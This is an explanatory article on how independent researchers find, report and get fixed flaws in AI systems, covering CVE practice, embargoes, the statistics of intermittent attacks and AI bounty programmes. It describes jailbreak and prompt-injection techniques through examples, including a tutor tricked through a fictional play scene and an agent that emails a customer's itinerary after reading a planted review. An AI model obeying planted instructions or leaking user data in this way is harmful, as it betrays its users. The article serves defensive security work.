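# Independent security research on AI systems: how flaws are found, reported and fixed, and how far this prevents exploitation

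## How outside researchers get software flaws fixed

Independent security researchers who study AI systems work outside the companies that make them. They look for ways to make an AI product misbehave, leak data or serve an attacker, then try to get the flaws fixed. Some are academics, some work for security firms, and others do this in their spare time. Most of the routines they follow are older than the products they test. People working in software security began developing these routines for ordinary programs in 1988, and AI developers have since adopted many of the procedures and much of the vocabulary.

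Security specialists usually call such a fault a vulnerability; "flaw" is a plainer word for the same thing. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a handbook from CERT/CC, the oldest coordinating body in the field, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. This definition includes bad configurations and unexpected interactions between two systems that each work as designed, as well as programming mistakes.

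### One flaw from discovery to repair

Sudo is a program on Linux computers that lets permitted users run commands with the powers of the administrator, or "root". In June 2023, version 1.9.14 changed how sudo looked up commands when a user asked it to work from a different root directory, an option that few people use. The change introduced a code flaw, meaning a flaw in conventional software that can be removed by changing the software. Anyone with an ordinary account on the machine could now become root, even if the administrator had given them no sudo rights.

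Mirch, who worked at the security firm Stratascale, found the flaw while going through sudo's rarely used options. On 1 April 2025, Mirch reported it privately to Todd Miller, who maintains sudo. Two days later Mirch asked whether the report had arrived, and Miller acknowledged it the same day (Mirch, 2025, *Vulnerability advisory*).

Somebody then has to reproduce the flaw. CERT/CC gives this job to the vendor or a coordinator, because some reports are too vague to reproduce and others describe problems the vendor already knows about. In this case Mirch had good evidence, a short program that carried out the attack on Ubuntu and Fedora, two widely used versions of Linux.

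On 7 April Mirch asked for a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier, a unique public number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. This flaw became CVE-2025-32463. Its entry in the public list, MITRE's *CVE-2025-32463* (2025), includes a severity score of 9.3, or "critical". The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns the answers to a fixed set of questions, such as how difficult the attack is and how much damage it can do, into a number from 0 to 10. Sudo's flaw got the worst possible answer to every question except one, because the attacker must already have access to the machine.

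Mirch had also reported a second, unrelated sudo flaw, and the maintainer proposed a patch for that one within days. The first flaw took longer, and Mirch asked for news four times between 23 April and 4 June. A patch came on 9 June, almost ten weeks after the report, and essentially reversed the 2023 change. Mirch tested it the next day and proposed a timetable for publication.

Most people get sudo from the organisations that assemble and distribute versions of Linux, not from its maintainer, and those organisations need time to prepare their own updates. So on 23 June, a week before public disclosure, the patch went to a private mailing list for distributors. Openwall, which publishes the rules for that list, allows at most 14 days of secrecy and prefers fewer than seven.

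On 30 June the finder and the maintainer both published accounts of the flaw. The maintainer's was an advisory, a public statement of what is wrong and what to do about it. In *CVE-2025-32463*, Miller (2025) listed the affected versions, gave 1.9.17p1 as the fixed one, and thanked Mirch. Miller also announced that a later release would remove the whole feature because it was hard to support safely and few people seemed to use it.

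Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, points out that a flaw is fixed for the end user only once the update is on the device. On 3 July a user complained in *CVE-2025-32463 sudo* (2025), a page where the Linux company Red Hat tracks the repair, that three current editions of Fedora still had sudo 1.9.15. An old version number alone is weak evidence that the flaw remains, because distributors often add a repair to an old version without renumbering it. But the next day another user wrote there that the public demonstration of the attack worked on Fedora 41.

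On 29 September 2025, three months after the patch, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that it knows attackers are exploiting. SecurityWeek had seen no earlier reports of such attacks, and said federal agencies now had three weeks to fix their systems. CISA did not name the attackers or the victims.

### The parties and what they want

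In CERT/CC's terms, the finder discovers the flaw and the reporter passes on the finding, and one person often does both. The vendor made or maintains the product, and may be a large corporation or a single open-source maintainer. The deployer has to install the fix, and may be anyone from a company's IT department to an individual user.

Finders generally want the flaw fixed and want credit for finding it. Miller's advisory thanked Mirch, and Stratascale got an article that ended with an invitation to do business. Some finders also want money. In 2009, three well-known researchers launched a campaign called "No More Free Bugs", arguing that companies were profiting from their unpaid labour.

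Vendors want time to fix a flaw and warning before it is published. Some would prefer that nothing be published, since they can lose customers when a flaw becomes known. CERT/CC has often dealt with companies that had never received a vulnerability report, and it compares their reactions to the stages of grief, including denial, anger, bargaining and acceptance.

Users want to keep working on a safe system, so they need to know that a flaw exists and what to do about it. Every update takes them some effort. Attackers want to learn the details while many machines are still unpatched. A published patch also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the old code with the new to see what changed.

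A coordinator helps when the finder and the vendor cannot manage on their own, most obviously when there are many vendors. In July 2024 the security company ESET found a flaw in a program that runs while a computer starts up. Microsoft had signed the program, so most modern PCs trusted it, and an attacker could use it to get past Secure Boot, which blocks untrusted software during startup. Seven companies shipped the program in their recovery products. ESET reported the flaw to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which agreed on 23 July to help, set a publication date 90 days ahead, and had reached the affected vendors by 5 August.

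The vendors' first patch fixed the reported flaw but introduced another with the same root cause. ESET found the new flaw in review, and a second patch followed eight days later. Microsoft then had to revoke its trust in the old copies, because an attacker could copy one onto a machine that had never had the recovery software. ESET and Microsoft therefore agreed to move publication from October 2024 to January 2025. CERT/CC had also alerted companies that sold none of the affected products but whose customers would need the update. In CERT/CC's note on the case, Sarvepalli gives 30 July as the date Red Hat was notified. ESET had seen no sign of real attacks by the time it published.

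### Full disclosure, secrecy and the embargo

Locksmiths were already arguing in the nineteenth century about whether to publish the defects of locks, which some of them wanted to keep within the trade. In computing, full disclosure is the position that researchers should publish everything about a flaw immediately. Its supporters argue that customers can't demand a repair for a flaw they have never heard of, and that vendors have little reason to pay for repairs their customers don't demand. They also argue that administrators who know about a flaw can at least switch off the affected feature, and that criminals may already know about it, in which case secrecy leaves only the victims uninformed. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in 2007 that public scrutiny was the only reliable way to improve security.

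The opponents reply that most users can do nothing with the details of a flaw until a patch exists, while an attacker can use them the same day. Publication also reveals the flaw to people who could never have found it themselves.

Much depends on a matter of fact that neither side can usually settle in a given case, namely whether anyone else already knows. If the finder is alone, silence until the patch protects people. If not, silence protects the attackers who got there first. CERT/CC warns finders against assuming that they are alone: what one person can find, another can too. (Some people keep flaws secret for a different reason. They mean to use them, or to sell them to someone who will.)

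In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread across the early internet. The people fighting it were scattered over many sites and had no common point of contact, so DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had CERT/CC set up that month at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Its charter was to serve as a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities and to help experts talk to one another, and it has coordinated disclosures ever since.

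Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) developed as a compromise between the two camps. The finder tells those who can fix the flaw and gives them time to act before the public learns of it. This was earlier called "responsible disclosure", a name that goes back to an essay by Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, against what he called information anarchy. Microsoft later asked people to use the more neutral name, CVD, instead. CERT/CC describes CVD as a way of reducing the attacker's advantage while the flaw is being fixed. In its account, participants keep asking what they should do with what they know and who else needs to know it, and the process ends when no further action is needed and nobody else needs to be told.

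The period of agreed silence is called the embargo. Without a deadline, a slow vendor could postpone publication forever, so finders set one, usually 90 days. Google Project Zero (2019) attaches its terms to every report it sends. It publishes the details 30 days after the fix if the vendor releases one within the 90 days, and otherwise publishes when the 90 days run out. According to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*, many other research teams model their policies on Project Zero's, and Facebook's researchers were among those who followed it in 2020.

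The 90-day deadline is a convention, and some organizations use others. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days. CERT/CC has typically published after 45 days when a vendor refuses to act or cannot be reached. The wait is shorter when there are signs that attackers are already using a flaw, and some policies cut it to seven days. Sudo's embargo lasted exactly 90 days, although Mirch mentions no deadline.

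Since July 2025, Project Zero has also been trying out partial early disclosure. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publicly names the vendor, the product and the deadline, but withholds the technical details. The running list, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, includes flaws that the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

All of this depends on the finder being able to reach somebody at the vendor. A disclosure programme is a published channel for reports, with rules for using it. A disclosure programme that pays for valid reports is called a bug bounty. Programmes of either kind, paid or unpaid, may include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules in good faith.

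### The parts of an AI system

A chatbot or an AI agent that serves customers is a software product too, and much of it is ordinary code. Its core is the model weights, which are typically billions of numbers. A computer, rather than a programmer, set these numbers by adjusting them during training on large amounts of data until the model gave useful responses.

An example shows what the other parts do. Suppose a customer asks a travel company's booking assistant about trains to Vienna. The surrounding software, which includes the website, the account system and the code that connects everything, checks who the customer is. It then places the question after the system prompt, a text that sets out the assistant's role and the company's rules for it. A classifier, which is a separate model that screens for dangerous content, may check the question before the main model receives it. The main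 model then uses its weights to produce a response. If it needs a timetable, it outputs a request for a tool, which is a function, such as a web search or a calendar, that the surrounding software runs for it. The results go back to the model as more text. A second classifier may check the finished answer before the customer sees it.

A safeguard is any measure that stops misuse of a model. Classifiers are one kind. Another is refusal training, which changes the model's weights so that it turns down certain requests. Developers also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns of use.

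A flaw can be in any of these parts. A mistake in the account system that let one customer read another's conversations would be a code flaw, and the finder could report it much as Mirch reported the flaw in sudo. A behavioural flaw is in how the trained model responds to some inputs. It has no single faulty line to correct, which is one reason CERT/CC expects AI to strain a process built around vendors and patches. The behavioural flaws that researchers report most often are jailbreaks and prompt injections.

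A jailbreak is an input or method that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. For example, a developer might train an AI homework tutor to explain essays but never to write them. The tutor declines when a pupil asks for an essay on the French Revolution. The pupil then asks for a play scene in which a student reads such an essay aloud, and the tutor writes the scene with the whole essay in it. A jailbreak that works across a wide range of forbidden requests is called a universal jailbreak.

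In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants text in material that an AI system reads, and the system obeys that text as if the user had written it. For example, a user might ask an assistant to compare the reviews of three restaurants, one of which has added a line to its web page telling any AI system to recommend the soup. The assistant then praises the soup, though no reviewer mentioned it. The attack can work because the user's request and the web page both reach the model as text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which words have the user's authority.

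## How behavioural flaws differ from code flaws

Suppose a researcher tells the travel company that its booking assistant can reveal a stranger's itinerary. The company can't tell from this alone what is wrong, because at least three different faults could cause the leak.

The account system might confuse two customer numbers and hand the assistant the wrong file, which would be a code flaw.

Or the code might do exactly what its programmers intended. The company lets the assistant look up a customer's bookings, read hotel reviews on the web and send email. The researcher plants an instruction in a review, and when the assistant reads it while helping another customer, it emails that customer's itinerary to the researcher. The company's mistake was to combine those three abilities, which is a system-design flaw, meaning a flaw in how the parts of a system fit together.

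If a company trained its model on old customer emails, an odd request might make the model recite one, which would be a behavioural flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites a similar case, an attack in which Google researchers extracted some of ChatGPT's training data. The researchers told OpenAI privately and published after the usual 90 days.

Prompt injection usually involves both the model and the system's design. The model's tendency to follow planted instructions is a behavioural flaw, but the damage depends on what the rest of the system allows. An assistant that can only recommend restaurants will make a bad recommendation, while one that can send email may give away private data. Under Microsoft's bounty rules, as Cattell and colleagues describe them, a prompt injection counted only if it reached another user's privileged information.

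| | Code flaw | System-design flaw | Behavioural flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which policy does it violate? | Usually a security rule that nobody disputes | A limit on what outsiders can make the system do | The developer's view of what the model should do, which may be unwritten |
| Where does it sit? | In particular lines of code | In the permissions and connections between parts | Across the model's weights |
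| Does it reproduce? | Usually every time on the same version | Often only sometimes, if a model takes part | Often only sometimes, and a model update can change how often |
| When are two reports the same flaw? | When one correction removes both | When one design change removes both | Often unclear until someone tries a repair |
| Does it affect other vendors? | If they use the same code | If they combine the same powers | Sometimes, even without shared code |
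| What does "fixed" mean? | The faulty code is gone | The attacker gains little even if the model obeys | The attack works less often |

### Where software practice carries over

Code flaws in AI products need no new procedure, because the shared program libraries that developers use to build and run models, such as TensorFlow, contain the same sorts of programming mistakes as other software. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) point out in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that existing practice handles these flaws without any problem. They give the example of a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, a mistake that lets a program write beyond the memory it has reserved. The flaw received a CVE number, and the steps that worked for the sudo flaw also work here.

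Demonstrating a flaw is a little harder when the vendor runs the product on its own servers, because outsiders can't see which version they are using and can't reproduce the flaw once the vendor has fixed it. Cattell and colleagues count this among the difficulties of AI, but any web service has the same problem.

Many of the problems listed in CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* affect ordinary connected devices, such as web cameras, as well as AI. The list began with a study of internet-connected devices in 2014 and 2015, and CERT/CC later widened it to cover AI. It includes products whose inner workings analysts can't observe, a shortage of security tools, and developers who underestimate how hostile the outside world will be. It also includes components from other companies that a vendor ships without being able to inspect them, which in AI can mean a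 whole model. But CERT/CC also finds that, in conversations with AI developers, it isn't always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean.

There is therefore a decent case for starting from existing software security processes. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a working paper from Stanford, argues that applying existing disclosure policies to AI would make organisations more aware of weaknesses in the systems they adopt. In July 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held an expert workshop on the question with a Stanford programme. CSET reports that most participants endorsed experiments with extending existing cybersecurity processes to AI.

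### A CVE number for a learned flaw

Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, the home of CERT/CC, had already tried such an extension as a thought experiment. They asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. They followed two hypothetical numbers, one for a training method and one for a single trained model, through the stages of handling a vulnerability, from discovery to the response of the people running affected systems.

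Gradient descent trains a model by adjusting its weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce its errors. CERT/CC had already published a note warning that an attacker can make models trained this way misclassify things. For example, stickers on a stop sign might mislead a self-driving car. The note had no CVE number, so Spring and colleagues checked the CVE rules to see whether it should have one.

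Read strictly, the rules allowed a CVE number for the flaw in gradient descent. When many products share a specification or function that nobody can use securely, one number should cover all of them, and nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent. But nobody owns gradient descent or is responsible for maintaining it, and no list exists of the products that depend on it. Many organisations also require their staff to fix anything with a CVE number promptly, and there would have been no patch for them to install.

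Several people at CERT/CC therefore preferred to call the problem a type of weakness, like "buffer overflow", and types of weakness belong in a separate catalogue. Spring and colleagues left the disagreement unresolved. When they tried to score the problem's severity with CVSS, they got 10.0, the maximum, which they took as a sign that CVSS suited such flaws badly.

A single trained model looks more like a product, since somebody released it, it has a version, and people may use it for years. Spring and colleagues illustrated this case with an imaginary entry, "CVE-tee", based on a real experiment in which other researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that stopped two well-known image-recognition systems from detecting the wearer. The entry had the advantage of allowing specific advice. For instance, a site that relied on one of these detectors could switch to infrared cameras, because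 a pattern that gives off heat is much harder to make than a printed shirt.

The drawback of giving models CVE entries was the number of entries. According to Spring and colleagues, every trained model as of 2020 was vulnerable to an attacker who knew how its developers had defended it, so every product containing a model would have an open CVE entry from release, with no date for closing it. People also copy and retrain models, and somebody would have to work out which copies had inherited the flaw. Spring and colleagues, writing two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, still expected no more than several hundred model entries a year, compared with about 20,000 CVE numbers of all kinds in 2019.

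Spring and colleagues also saw a conflict over when to disclose flaws. Academic machine learning researchers, who had written more than 1,900 papers on attacks since 2014, tended to publish without warning anyone first, while security teams expected an embargo. Spring and colleagues thought that giving each flaw an identifying number might at least get the two groups talking, but worried that researchers would see it as a mark against their models and stop sharing them.

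The experiment ended without a recommendation, but the kind of connection they wanted now exists. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* (July 2026) describes FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws that can pass reports to CERT/CC's own platform. Specialists there review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

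### When two reports describe the same flaw

In software security, flaws count as separate if they need separate fixes. If two web browsers contain the same kind of mistake but each needs its own fix, each gets its own CVE number. Several versions of one browser share a number if the same fix works for all of them. When it is unclear whether two problems can be fixed separately, the rules that Spring and colleagues examined favour a single number, because splitting an entry later is easier than merging two.

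This is hard to apply to the homework tutor. One researcher gets an essay out of it with the play scene. Another asks for a diary entry in which a character copies out the essay. A third asks in a language the developer rarely tested. The play and the diary look like one flaw, since both hide the request inside a story, and the language looks like another. But there are no faulty lines of code to check that grouping against.

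To find out how many flaws there are, the developer could train the tutor to refuse the play scene and then measure how often the other two requests still work. If the diary request now fails and the foreign-language request succeeds as often as before, there were two flaws. But if the developer instead adds a classifier that blocks any finished answer containing an essay, all three requests might fail, and by the same rule there was only one flaw.

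So the count of flaws depends partly on how the developer chooses to fix them. This affects researchers because a bounty may pay only the first person to report a given flaw. It also makes totals hard to compare. A company that has fixed 40 jailbreaks may have done more than a company that has fixed ten, or it may have counted different wordings of the same jailbreak separately.

The Secure Boot flaw that ESET found affected seven companies because they all shipped the same program, and each could check for it by looking for the file. A behavioural flaw can be transferable, meaning that it works against several developers' systems even when they share no code. The T-shirt fooled two detectors with different designs, possibly in part because both had learned from the same collection of images. Chatbots from different companies also learn from much the same public text, so some of their weaknesses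 probably overlap.

A jailbreak that works on three companies' models is three flaws to repair, because each company has to change its own system. But the researcher has only one secret to keep, and if one company publishes early, it exposes the other two. A "universal" jailbreak is one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests. It may work on one company's model and fail completely on another's, so the finder has to test whether it transfers. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, therefore goes too far when it concludes that universal jailbreaks are coordination problems and not single-vendor bugs.

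No settled procedure exists for handling attacks that transfer between models. In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) published advice on programmes for reporting ways around safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the questions they left for further research, including how different organisations might work together on these attacks.

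### Reproducing a flaw that works only sometimes

Mirch could send sudo's maintainer a short program and expect it to work on any affected machine. Researchers can rarely count on this with a language model. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the surrounding software usually picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. The model can therefore refuse a request and then give the forbidden answer when it receives the same request again.

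A screenshot shows that an attack worked once. To show how well it works, the researcher has to repeat it and count, and a small count leaves a lot of doubt. Statisticians express this doubt as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. A common choice for success rates is the Wilson interval. If an attack succeeds in a share *p* of *n* tries, and *z* is 1.96, the interval is:

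(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

A researcher whose attack succeeds in six of ten tries and another whose attack succeeds in sixty of a hundred would both report a success rate of 60%. The 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 83% for the first and about 50% to 69% for the second, so the first researcher can't say whether the attack usually works. If the vendor then tries the first researcher's attack ten times and succeeds four times, its interval is about 17% to 69%, which overlaps so much with the researcher's that the two results don't contradict each other.

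Testing an attack only a few times can also make a useless repair look effective. If an attack works 60% of the time and a vendor tries it ten times before and ten times after a repair that has no effect, the second round will have at least three fewer successes about one time in eight.

A vendor can easily miss an attack that rarely succeeds. If an attack works 1% of the time, ten tries will all fail in about 90% of cases, so a vendor that stops there will probably close the report as impossible to reproduce. An attacker who automates the requests can try 300 times, which gives about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), though account monitoring might detect the failed attempts.

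These figures hold only if the tries are independent and the true rate stays the same. But the vendor may update the model halfway through. The researcher may also have repeated one wording a hundred times, which shows how often that wording works but gives little information about the method behind it. Some systems also adapt to each user. In the CSET policy brief *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) warn that a flaw may then exist for one user but not for others who started from the same model.

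A success rate also has to be compared with a baseline, because people expect models to make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it let one unwanted email through is almost useless, and even thousands of missed emails may require only the next routine retraining, but a report that describes an easy way to get past the filter is valuable. For outputs that a developer considers unacceptable even once, a single verified case is enough.

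### What "fixed" means

Sudo's maintainer removed the flaw by reversing the change that had caused it. Spring and colleagues define a fix as removing the vulnerable code or retiring the system, so this was a fix. A mitigation leaves the vulnerable part in place but makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. By these definitions, most of what a developer can do about a behavioural flaw is mitigation. Extra training and classifiers can make an attack fail more often, but nobody can identify the part of the model that contained the flaw and show that it is gone.

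Lohn and Hoffman expected this, writing that patches for machine-learning systems often fix only part of the vulnerability and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. Users would therefore have to take over some of the responsibility for security from vendors, and disclosures should explain how users can protect themselves as well as what vendors should repair.

They also thought that attacks on machine learning were brittle and had so far done less damage in the real world than in the laboratory. That view dates from March 2022, before ChatGPT, and has held up less well. A jailbreak is text that anyone can paste into a chat window, and in September 2025 Infosecurity Magazine reported that criminals had become adept at getting past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude.

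The most pessimistic argument about repair concerns prompt injection, and it starts from a comparison with SQL injection that many security specialists find natural. Websites often keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into an ordinary field, such as a search box. A carelessly written site pastes that text into its own command, and the database runs it. Prompt injection looks like the same mistake, because the system again treats a stranger's text as an instruction.

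Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the site's command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article published by the NCSC in December 2025. In the article, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix. A database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce a boundary between them, whereas a language model only predicts the next token in a sequence. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to prioritise instructions, but David C sees these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that has none.

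The article calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C thinks that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and less harmful, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad place to use one.

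The argument applies only to current models, and its conclusion is only that a complete cure may never come. It would not apply to a future model that kept instructions and data apart. It also leaves room for a good deal of repair outside the model. David C recommends that when a model processes text from some person, its powers should drop to what that person would be allowed. If the travel assistant loses access to bookings and email whenever it reads a stranger's review, the planted sentence can still sway the model, but the itinerary stays where it is. This repairs the system-design flaw but not the behavioural one. Limiting the restaurant assistant's tools would not have helped, because it did harm merely by recommending the soup.

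Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) sound more hopeful in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They say that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, but also that researchers consistently find new ways around safeguards. Both can be true if companies are fixing particular jailbreaks one after another while the general weakness, which is what David C is talking about, remains. A vendor that announces a fix should therefore say whether it has stopped one attack or a whole class of them, and how it measured this.

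### Flaws that are not about security

A model can do harm even when nobody is attacking it, for instance by marking down job applicants from one ethnic group. Such a flaw fits badly into the CVE system, whose definition of a vulnerability requires harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Roughly, someone must be able to read or alter something they shouldn't, or stop the component from working.

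Cattell and colleagues argue that these faults need a disclosure process too. Without one, they become public through press investigations, lawsuits and complaints on social media, usually after they have done damage. The outcome then depends on who noticed the fault. When the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over its articles, it had money and an audience that a smaller publisher would have lacked. Users also need to hear of a bias so they can change how they rely on the model, and the vendor deserves a chance to correct it.

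Under a proposal called coordinated flaw disclosure, a flaw is any unexpected behaviour of a model that falls outside its stated intent and scope. The vendor first publishes the intent and scope in an extended model card, a document that describes the model. The intent describes what the model is for, with figures if possible. For example, the maker of a malware detector might promise false alarms on no more than one harmless file in a thousand. The scope sets out the model's limits, including known problems that the vendor can't or won't solve within a year.

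Anyone who finds behaviour that contradicts the card can submit the inputs and outputs that show it. The vendor checks the examples, decides whether they break a promise on the card, and may object that they are unrepresentative. If the vendor rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel. Cattell and colleagues regard the panel as essential because the vendor is often the only party with the data to verify a claim, and the panel could examine that data in confidence. The system would keep the examples from accepted reports and rerun them periodically, because the old behaviour may return in a later version of the model.

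*We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, an account from the organisers' side, describes a trial at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference held in Las Vegas in August 2024. The organisers stated in the model card what the model was meant to do, and asked for reports on one topic at a time. Participants supported their claims using Inspect, a testing tool from AISI, and the organisers paid for well-supported reports that the model did not behave as the card said. This let the organisers judge reports against a written standard, using a reasonable number of examples. But everyone there had agreed to take part, so the trial did not test whether the approach works with a vendor that has not agreed.

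A vendor judged against its own model card can limit what counts as a flaw by promising little in it. Cattell and colleagues contrast the long card for Meta's Llama 2 with the sparse one for a Mistral model that other developers were meant to build on. One of their own example scope statements excludes prompt injection. They propose a "common use" clause, under which a purpose comes into scope once enough people use the model for it, whatever the vendor intended. They do not say how many people would be enough.

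Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks in their disclosure policies. At the other companies, someone who finds a behavioural flaw has to guess whether the company would regard it as a flaw.

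## Programmes that invite and pay for AI flaw reports

A company can publish rules on which flaws it wants reported, who may look for them, what proof it needs and what it will pay, so that finders don't have to guess. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a bounty programme with such rules for its code and servers on HackerOne, a website that hosts disclosure programmes for many companies.

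Under the rules it published in May 2026, Anthropic pays for a report only if it includes a working demonstration and enough detail for staff to repeat it. Testers have to create their accounts with a HackerOne email address and mark their requests with their user name, which helps Anthropic confirm what they did. They may exploit a flaw only as far as they must to prove it exists. When two people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays the first, and it pays a single bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause.

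The rule on duplicates can cost a researcher money when the company is planning a broad fix. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, asks the user's permission before it runs a command. In May 2026 Anthropic was reworking this permission step, and it warned that it would probably close a new report of a way to bypass it as a duplicate if the rework was going to fix the flaw. A researcher could therefore report a bypass that nobody had seen before and be paid nothing. A report that leads only to a new warning in the documentation may earn $100.

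Strict rules on proof save time for the people who read the reports. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 because they were receiving so many unreliable reports, some written with AI. Anthropic reserves the right to close AI-written reports that turn out to be false or purely theoretical.

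### What OpenAI pays for security flaws

OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023 with rewards of up to $20,000. Pringle (2023) reports in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* that hundreds of people signed up and found 14 flaws within 24 hours. That count doesn't show how serious the flaws were. In 2025 the company raised its top reward to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*.

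OpenAI most recently raised its bug bounty rewards on 2 November 2026. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Before bonuses, a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn $30,000, and the limit for exceptional flaws is still $100,000.

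To reach the advertised $172,000, a finder needs every bonus at once. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a multiplier of 1.30 for flaws in recent features and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The remaining bonus rewards loyalty, and rises through five tiers as a researcher keeps contributing. Since OpenAI's example comes to $171,925, the top loyalty multiplier must also be 1.15:

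$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

The same multipliers apply to another of OpenAI's examples, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. Clubic reports that the reward for it would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, which is $30,000 increased by all three bonuses. A well-demonstrated report of the same flaw in an older feature would earn at most $34,500 before any loyalty bonus. OpenAI presented these sums as illustrations and had not paid anyone the $171,925.

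The maximum reward is a poor guide to what finders usually receive. Punto Informatico notes that under OpenAI's old rates, a flaw that let an attacker read users' messages could in principle earn $100,000. Researchers at Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats. The new rates apply to reports still waiting for a reward, and OpenAI will pay the difference on bounties it awarded in the 30 days before the announcement.

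### A bounty for hijacked agents

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a safety bounty for problems that can cause harm without meeting its definition of a security vulnerability. The same staff sort reports for the safety and security bounties and can move a report from one to the other. The journalist Quinn put the safety bounty's top reward at $7,500, far below the security bounty's.

The first target of OpenAI's programme is prompt injection against agents, meaning products that browse the web or take other actions for a user. A report qualifies only if the planted text hijacks a victim's agent, makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information, and works at least 50% of the time. OpenAI also accepts several other kinds of report, including ways to evade an account ban and outputs that reveal proprietary information about how its models reason.

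The 50% rule keeps staff from spending time on flukes, but the success rate is a poor measure of danger. Suppose a planted sentence on a popular recipe page fools one agent in ten. That rate is well below the threshold, but if 5,000 people send their agents to the page, about 500 of them could lose private data.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't set a number of tries, and with only a few, whether an attack near the threshold is accepted depends largely on chance. If staff try an attack ten times and require at least five successes, they will reject an attack that works 60% of the time in about one case in six. They will accept one that works 40% of the time in more than one case in three. A finder with a borderline attack would benefit from sending a long record of attempts.

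OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, such as one that makes a model use rude language or repeat information that anyone can find with a search engine. It may still pay for a flaw outside its list if the flaw leads directly to user harm and a specific step would fix it.

### Paying for jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks through separate programmes for people they have vetted. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the programmes concentrate on biological weapons.

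For its first campaign, in July 2025, OpenAI wrote ten questions on biological and chemical safety that its model was supposed to refuse. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got all ten answered, each in a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI repeated the contest for GPT-5 in August, with the added rule that the prompt must not trigger the company's moderation. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, offered the same $25,000 for getting five questions answered. OpenAI has since turned these campaigns into a continuing programme for GPT-5.6 and later models, and raised the reward to $50,000.

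A fixed list of questions makes it much easier to prove that a jailbreak is universal. Without one, a finder could try a method on a hundred requests and report only the five that worked. But success on the list doesn't show that a prompt works on other topics. One that gets through all five biology questions might still fail on requests about cyberattacks. The programme also wouldn't pay for a prompt that works only on cyberattacks.

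Offering the main prize only to the first winner also has a drawback. A second researcher with a different jailbreak has no guarantee of payment, though OpenAI may give smaller awards for partial success. The company needs to hear about both jailbreaks, because fixing one may leave the other working.

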